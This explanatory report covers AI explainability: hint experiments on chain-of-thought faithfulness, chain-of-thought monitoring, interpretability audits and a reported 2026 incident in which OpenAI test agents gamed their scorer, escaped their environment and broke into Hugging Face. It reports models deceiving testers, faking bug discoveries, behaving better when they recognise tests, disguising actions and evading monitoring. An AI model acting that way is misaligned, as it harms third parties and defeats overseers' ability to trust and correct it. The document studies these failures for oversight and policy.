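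Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public parameters. He asked each one 498 questions, first without hints and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in more than 10,000 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were only weakly related to model size. The table shows the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

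| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

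The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure, so their explanations are more useful for detecting cheating than for finding out whether a model deferred to an authority. Some of the answer changes may have been accidental, since each model answered the question without a hint only once. Accidental changes would lower the disclosure rate most for the earlier-conversation hint, which changed the fewest answers.

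DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's experiment was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. The definition can make a large difference. Young's main judge, a language model, checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any text that mentioned the hint and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present his opinion as their reason.

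Ordinary users may see even less if they receive only the final answer. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, so they may just have been brief.

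Mayne and colleagues object to hint experiments because newer models increasingly ignore the hints, which leaves few switched answers to examine. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The objection is weaker for the models Young tested, which still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs.

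### How a useful explanation can omit the decisive cause

The same model could score well on Mayne and colleagues' test and badly on a hint experiment. Suppose a bank screens applications with a language model that refuses people with high debts and also refuses everyone from one district. Its explanations only ever mention debts. A tester assembles 100 pairs of similar applicants. In 90 pairs, debts settle the second answer, so a predictor who has read the explanation gets it right. In the other 10, the district settles it and the predictor is wrong. If the predictor scored 70% without explanations, the normalised gain is

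(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 67%

which is far better than any of the 18 real models achieved. Yet for the ten applicants whose district decided the matter, the explanation leaves out the only fact they would want to challenge.

Hint experiments examine only cases like those ten, because researchers discard every answer that the hint did not change. The disclosure rate is how often explanations name the hint in these cases, so a rate of 25% is compatible with a normalised gain of 35%, which reflects how well explanations work over a range of ordinary cases.

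An explanation that omits a cause can also score well if it names a correlated factor instead, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. If people in the refused district tend to have higher debts, "high debts" will predict most of their refusals whether or not the model used debts. Omitting a cause that never varies in the test cannot lower the score at all. Suppose the bank's instructions to the model contain a careless sentence about freelancers. The model gets the same instructions for every applicant, so comparing salaried applicants will never reveal that sentence's effect.

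A tester who suspects a cause can vary it deliberately, as the researchers did with gender in the car dilemma, but the explanation does not show what it leaves out. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether models that explain themselves faithfully when misreporting brings no advantage would still do so when it does. Studies of models' internal computation add to the doubt because they have found models describing a different method from the one they used.

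### Reading the chain of thought for warning signs

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that a chain of thought might be useful even if it is incomplete. It proposes monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent. Developers can then block the model's action or examine it more closely. A monitor needs only enough text to reveal that something is wrong, not the full reasons for an answer. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

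Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal such plans. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers each time they produce a piece of text. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it back on the next pass. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last must therefore go through the text, which serves as working memory. People can usually understand that text because the model first learned to write from human language.

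The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. This is a weaker basis for monitoring, because training could remove the tendency, and a model might stop writing out its reasoning if it detected that someone was reading it.

In the hint experiments, copying a professor's answer takes so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write it down. The disclosure rates therefore measure only the model's propensity to write out its reasoning. They don't show that a model could plan a long cyberattack without leaving traces in its text. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that existing tests of faithfulness mix up whether a model tends to write out its reasoning with whether it needs to, and that they mostly use simple questions.

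But many of the decisions people want explained are simple. A language model can refuse the translator's loan in a single step, and if her address was the deciding factor, the model could have reached that decision without writing it down. The need to write out complex reasoning could help a developer catch an elaborate plan, but it is little help to a person who wants the reason for a short decision.

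Even for elaborate plans, where some of the reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part might not. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the task didn't require one. They also leave open whether the worst harms will always need long reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

### How monitorability could be lost

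Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently build models. Training that rewards only correct final answers does nothing to keep a model's text readable, and in earlier experiments such training made language models drift away from ordinary English. If developers reward the chain of thought directly, for example for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns the reward but reflects its decisions less closely. Rewarding a pleasing final answer could have a similar but milder effect, since many of the same parameters produce the answer and the chain of thought.

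New architectures could also make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Some experimental models carry out long reasoning in numbers that never become words, so they don't need to write anything down. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's own tests in September 2026 showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the prospect of other companies copying the technique and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the position paper, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

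A standard would need an agreed measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that any capable language model can score with little compute: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). Neither shows whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To test this, Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. They also suggest testing directly how often monitors catch models that misbehave.

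They want developers to publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made similar recommendations in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in the documents they publish with new models.

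The position paper suggests that a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if rewarding good reasoning made a model much safer. It makes no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Users who see it could spot problems and report them. But a company whose customers read the reasoning has legal and commercial motives to train the model until the reasoning looks acceptable, and that training could remove the signs that a monitor needs.

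## Reading a language model's internal computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One part of the model estimated the answer's approximate size, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two results to get 95.

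Haiku's explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is not faithful, because it does not describe how Haiku computed the sum. A test of simulatability would probably miss this, since anyone who believed the explanation would correctly predict every sum that Haiku gets right. Detecting it requires mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe a neural network's computation in terms that people can understand.

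Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

### Features and the replacement model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, artificial neurons respond to each token, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

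To find features, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the neurons of the first. They call the result a replacement model. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λS

where

- yₗ is the output of the original neurons in layer l;
- ŷₗ is the replacement's imitation of that output;
- S is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features;
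- λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Because of the penalty, an average of only 235 of Haiku's 30 million features are active on each token. Without it, the replacement could use all its features at once and would be as hard to read as the original. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add error nodes, which contain the difference between the two models. These nodes make the two models' outputs identical on that prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node, so a calculation that runs mainly through error nodes remains unexplained.

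### Following the sum through the graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An arrow from node s to node t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them. A feature adds up its incoming arrows and becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

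Suppose the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.6 for each of these endings that is present (these numbers are invented). For 36 + 59 its input is 1.2, which activates it, but for 36 + 58 its input is only 0.6, so it stays off.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which run side by side.

| Stage | Estimating the size | Finding the last digit |
|---|---|---|
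| Reading a number | Something near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Combining two numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough because it is only needed to pick among 85, 95 and 105. Ameisen and colleagues describe a third path of intermediate precision.

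The features in the middle row act as a lookup table. Like many people, Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs features for particular pairs of digits before it can detect their sum. A feature that detected "the sum is 5" directly from the digits would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each digit contributes a fixed amount to the feature's input, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same number as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals both pass the threshold, at least one of the others must pass it too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

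The table is a heavily simplified version of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces by 20% the share of behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so researchers group related features by hand to make the diagram readable.

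### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it with interventions, in which they change the activity of a group of features inside Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before they measure the results.

When researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that Haiku handles size and last digit separately, but it leaves some details unexplained.

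The same lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic questions. In one academic citation, Haiku correctly gave 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could get this year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the year changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku on a medical question, which is closer to the decisions people want explained. They described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked what other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The description never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about reduced appetite,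 which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis in the graph.

LIME can show that the snow in a photograph affected the answer "wolf". An intervention on features can also test the steps between the input and the answer. A doctor who saw that Haiku had considered pre-eclampsia and a gallbladder problem could compare this with her own reasoning. But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it doesn't show doctors can rely on such tools without expert oversight.

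### How much the method misses

The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. Without error nodes, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Unusual inputs are even harder to trace. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request. Such gaps limit the method's usefulness against deliberate misuse.

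The graphs also do not show how the model directs its attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The researchers asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options. It correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but did not show how Haiku identified B as the correct option.

Another risk is that the replacement model gets the same result through a different computation. The researchers compared the two models by making the same change in each. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

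People can also misread the features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the "6 plus 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request a model should refuse, so a mislabeled refusal feature might go unnoticed.

Interpreting these graphs is slow. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, according to Lindsey and colleagues. But when Anthropic announced the research, it said understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A bank that refused 1,000 applicants a month could not explain each refusal this way.

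Lindsey and colleagues accept that a safety audit that finds nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous fault, and an audit detects such faults 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 7.7% (0.075 / 0.975). If the audit detected such faults 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.1%. These detection rates are hypothetical, and no one has measured the real one.

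### Words that the model has not written

A newer method is faster but does not produce the full graph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which can be applied at any point in a model's processing to list words that the model is disposed to say, then or later.

Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some layer. The researchers measure how a tiny change in h would alter the model's final state, on the current token and on later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This average is a matrix, J. The scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

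softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final state into scores for the next word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix up what the state represents with the use the model makes of it there.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but while it did so the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When the researchers told it to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7.

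They call the states made up of a few such word patterns the J-space. To test whether these patterns affect the output, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still continued the passage in Spanish. According to Anthropic, a model that cannot use its J-space still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts, but loses more complex abilities.

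In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of replies Anthropic invited from outside experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people can report their slow, step-by-step thinking but often invent reasons for what they do automatically. They suspect a similar split in language models, which may help explain the mismatch they cite between how a model adds and how it describes adding. If they are right, a model's explanation of itself could be fairly accurate for a deliberate calculation but guesswork for a routine one. They add that the evidence is still thin.

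### Internal evidence in model audits

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe the tests they ran before release. Most of these tests examine what a model does, so two models that behave the same way for very different reasons get the same result.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic tested it with fabricated search results that accused the company of disbanding its interpretability team and deploying unsafe models. The model left out the accusations and reported invented progress in interpretability. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the search results, the top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". They concluded that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it. This is a less worrying reason for ignoring the results than protecting Anthropic, which a reader might infer from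 the reply, but it does not excuse inventing progress.

In a test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its own text contained any word suggesting deception.

The finding most relevant to an assessment concerns models that recognise tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. But it often wrote that the situation was a test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. The researchers then removed the patterns for these and similar words from the model's internal state.

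| | Unchanged model | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the situation was a test | 71% of runs | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 |

The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, although it still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5 had already reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested led to more misbehaviour in some cases. The model's good test results were therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave with real users.

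Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is hesitant about the blackmail experiment. Removing a pattern may simply make the model less likely to write the word "test", and not having written that it is in a test may itself change how the model acts. The experiment would then be weaker evidence about unspoken recognition than it appears to be.

Nanda finds the method convincing overall. His group reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters, but could not reproduce the results for arithmetic and poetry, perhaps because the model is weaker or the group made mistakes. The lens also takes little compute, since averaging over ten prompts works almost as well as averaging over 1,000. Nanda expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour and less useful for confirming them, because it will miss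 things and produce false positives. For example, it can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, much as routine Spanish does.

### Training models to report on themselves

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues took the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers and trained models to state them in ordinary language. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of the same kind. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other was more capable.

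That agrees with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, and it would make internal evidence much easier to read. But such a model learns to reproduce the output of existing methods. If they mislabel a feature, as Ameisen and colleagues did with "6 plus 9", the model learns to repeat the error fluently.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a related method called counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This suggests that the training changed what guided the model's behaviour as well as what it said when asked to reflect. A developer who both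 trains the J-space and uses it for audits would still need to check that the words in it remain connected to the model's behaviour. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar worry about rewarding a readable chain of thought.

### What this can do for trust

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for this research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that AI systems might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work. He compared the goal to a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He also noted that mortgage lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

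Amodei's argument rests on a real weakness of behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test can pass it and behave differently afterwards, and the blackmail experiment gives some evidence for this concern. However, an audit can give him the assurance he wants only if it finds most of the faults that exist, and neither the graphs nor the J-lens comes close to showing that it would. Amodei also has an interest in the matter, since his company sells the models and produced most of the research described here.

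Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In March 2025 it reported that a popular method of finding features did worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with weights fit to labelled examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team proposed choosing concrete safety problems, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress by results on test tasks.

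Nanda and Amodei differ more about what would count as success than about methods. Nanda welcomed the J-lens and wants to use it on Google's Gemini models. He considers a tool worthwhile if it gives an auditor a useful idea that she can check in other ways, and he expects such tools to matter more as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Amodei's goal requires that finding no problem be a good reason to believe there is none. The evidence so far supports Nanda's pragmatic use much better, as it did with LIME, which helped developers find faults but could not certify that a model had none.

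Even if the methods become reliable, their results may still be opaque to most people. Afroogh and colleagues point out that opacity depends on who is looking, so a model can be transparent to its developers and remain a black box to everyone else. If a bank gave the translator a perfectly faithful graph of the computation behind its refusal, with hundreds of nodes, she would have to trust someone else's explanation of it.

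Her trust would then depend on the expert. That could still be an improvement, because patients benefit from scans they can't read. But patients can take a scan to a second doctor, and radiologists have track records. The company that makes Claude also reads its internals, and outsiders can't repeat the work without access to the parameters. Nanda's replication shows what outsiders can do when the parameters are public.

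Researchers can build a track record for the readers by hiding faults in models and counting how many the readers find. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a problem in a model and several other teams identified it, some with interpretability tools. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, it showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which hardly appeared in a comparison model without that training. Nanda was not especially impressed, because he suspects that such faults are easy to detect. The translator could learn little about hard faults from a record built on easy ones. But if independent experts kept finding well-hidden faults and also published their misses, she could judge their reliability without reading any graphs.

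## The Hugging Face incident and disclosure by AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in gave outside experts a real failure to explain. An agent is a language model that can use a computer to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment.

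### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI later published its own chronology in a technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
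| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its own agents may have been responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face after an alert on 19 July about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

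### What the investigators could explain

OpenAI let three researchers spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions that the researchers had agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part, what the agents did and why.

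They worked from a copy of an improvised message board, where agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. From these records they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

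The motive was harder to establish. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and within hours had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks.

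The agents continued because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn from material on Hugging Face how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues therefore write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning about the scorer rather than stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group.

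The agents expected such a check, but OpenAI had not switched one on, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. An engineer who examined only the scorer would have seen no reason for the agents to attack anyone.

Earlier accounts gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also mentions a search for solutions. A developer who accepts this explanation might try to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better, but agents trying to find out how they will be graded would still have a reason to break in.

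### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues checked whether their records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they believe they saw a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

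The investigators did not have this coverage on their first two visits, when they had only about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply by whether the agent had used the board. The fuller records allowed them to correct at least one misreading. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others.

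The weakest part of the evidence is how Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These readers made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an agent that had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch any of the readers lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

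Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised, apparently to fool the scorer. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents seemed to make no effort to disguise their chains of thought, where they wrote openly about cheating. A chain of thought can omit the real cause of an answer, but plans this incriminating probably guided what the agents did.

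The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the agents' motive is an informed interpretation of what they wrote. A stronger test of motive would be to tell a new group of agents that the scorer ignores transcripts and see whether they still attack. The investigators could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

They also couldn't say how training had produced agents that would do this. That question was outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from their report to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI says it had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that these agents had been in training while an earlier, unintended message board existed. That makes the behaviour less surprising, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused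 it.

### Why the tests went on

The agents' mistake about the scorer helps explain why they tried to get into Hugging Face. But their opportunity to do so depended on decisions by OpenAI's staff, which the outside investigators had agreed not to assess.

OpenAI's own chronology contains several missed opportunities. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over a shared software service. They took the service offline and deployed fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

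OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board's significance. These disclosures are useful and unflattering to the company, but they explain little about why people acted as they did. For example, OpenAI reports that the on-call staff let the run continue, but not what risk they thought they were accepting.

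OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, OpenAI had not applied the system where the danger was greatest. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so the claim rests on the company's word.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. The complaint also states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alert came before Hugging Face informed it.

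The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that every major AI lab had found similar behaviour. Even if other labs did find similar behaviour, that does not answer the complaint, which is about how OpenAI contained its models.

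### The Medicare portal

OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the attack after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence and the public a day later. It could hardly have stayed silent for long, since Hugging Face and the police were looking for the attacker.

OpenAI was slower in another case. It learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A company may need time to establish what happened, but the government needed to know early to check for harm.

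The technical report of 26 August would not have filled the gap. It names or describes other organisations whose systems the agents used while attacking Hugging Face, and the Medicare access was a separate matter. Even a thorough report on one incident can leave readers unaware of how many others there have been.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint says 27 of these cases were made public. If both numbers are right, the public knows of a third of the cases at most. The rest may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about them.

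### What the rules require

By December 2026, several laws required developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information. Most of these disclosures go to authorities and the general public, unlike explanations under the right that CK used in Vienna. In September, OpenAI and other companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose promises no court can enforce.

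| Rules | What developers must tell | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, risk assessments and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, with some documents for companies that build on the model | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents | The public, and the state's emergency office for incidents | The Attorney General, who can seek penalties |
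| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and safety incidents | The public, and a state office for incidents | The state |
| White House accord | The results of independent assessments of safety controls | Depends on the agreement with each assessor | Assessors who work by agreement with the company |

Companies that sign the EU's code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. California's law allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York's will allow 72 hours.

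A reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack on Hugging Face fits neither description. The EU's rules are written for models on the European market, and the main model in the attack was never for sale. Bonta sued under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

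None of these reporting duties requires the developer to tell the victim, so a report to an office in California does not directly help an Australian agency. Data breach laws may require the developer to tell the victim in some cases.

The rules differ most in who checks the information. An authority that receives a report may be unable to tell what it omits. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, a significant addition because an auditor can compare a company's disclosures with its records. The effectiveness of an audit depends on whether the auditor sees all the records or only those the company selects.

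Bank supervisors have long asked for this kind of access. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator set a precedent in 2011 with guidance that models should be validated by people who did not build them and documented well enough for others to understand. Under Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, Canada's bank supervisor will expect banks to keep an inventory of their models, including AI, and to assess and monitor the risk of each. An examiner could therefore ask to see the tests of the model used to refuse the translator a loan. The translator would not see those tests, and a bank that rents its model from an AI developer can pass on only what the developer has told it.

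### Whether disclosure earns trust

The polls on attitudes to AI do not show whether OpenAI's report made anyone trust the company more. In *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, Washenko (2026) welcomed the transparency but thought it was a poor substitute for being able to trust the company's people.

Even a rise in trust would not show that the trust was warranted. Disclosure can support warranted trust only if a company that behaved worse would have to publish a worse report.

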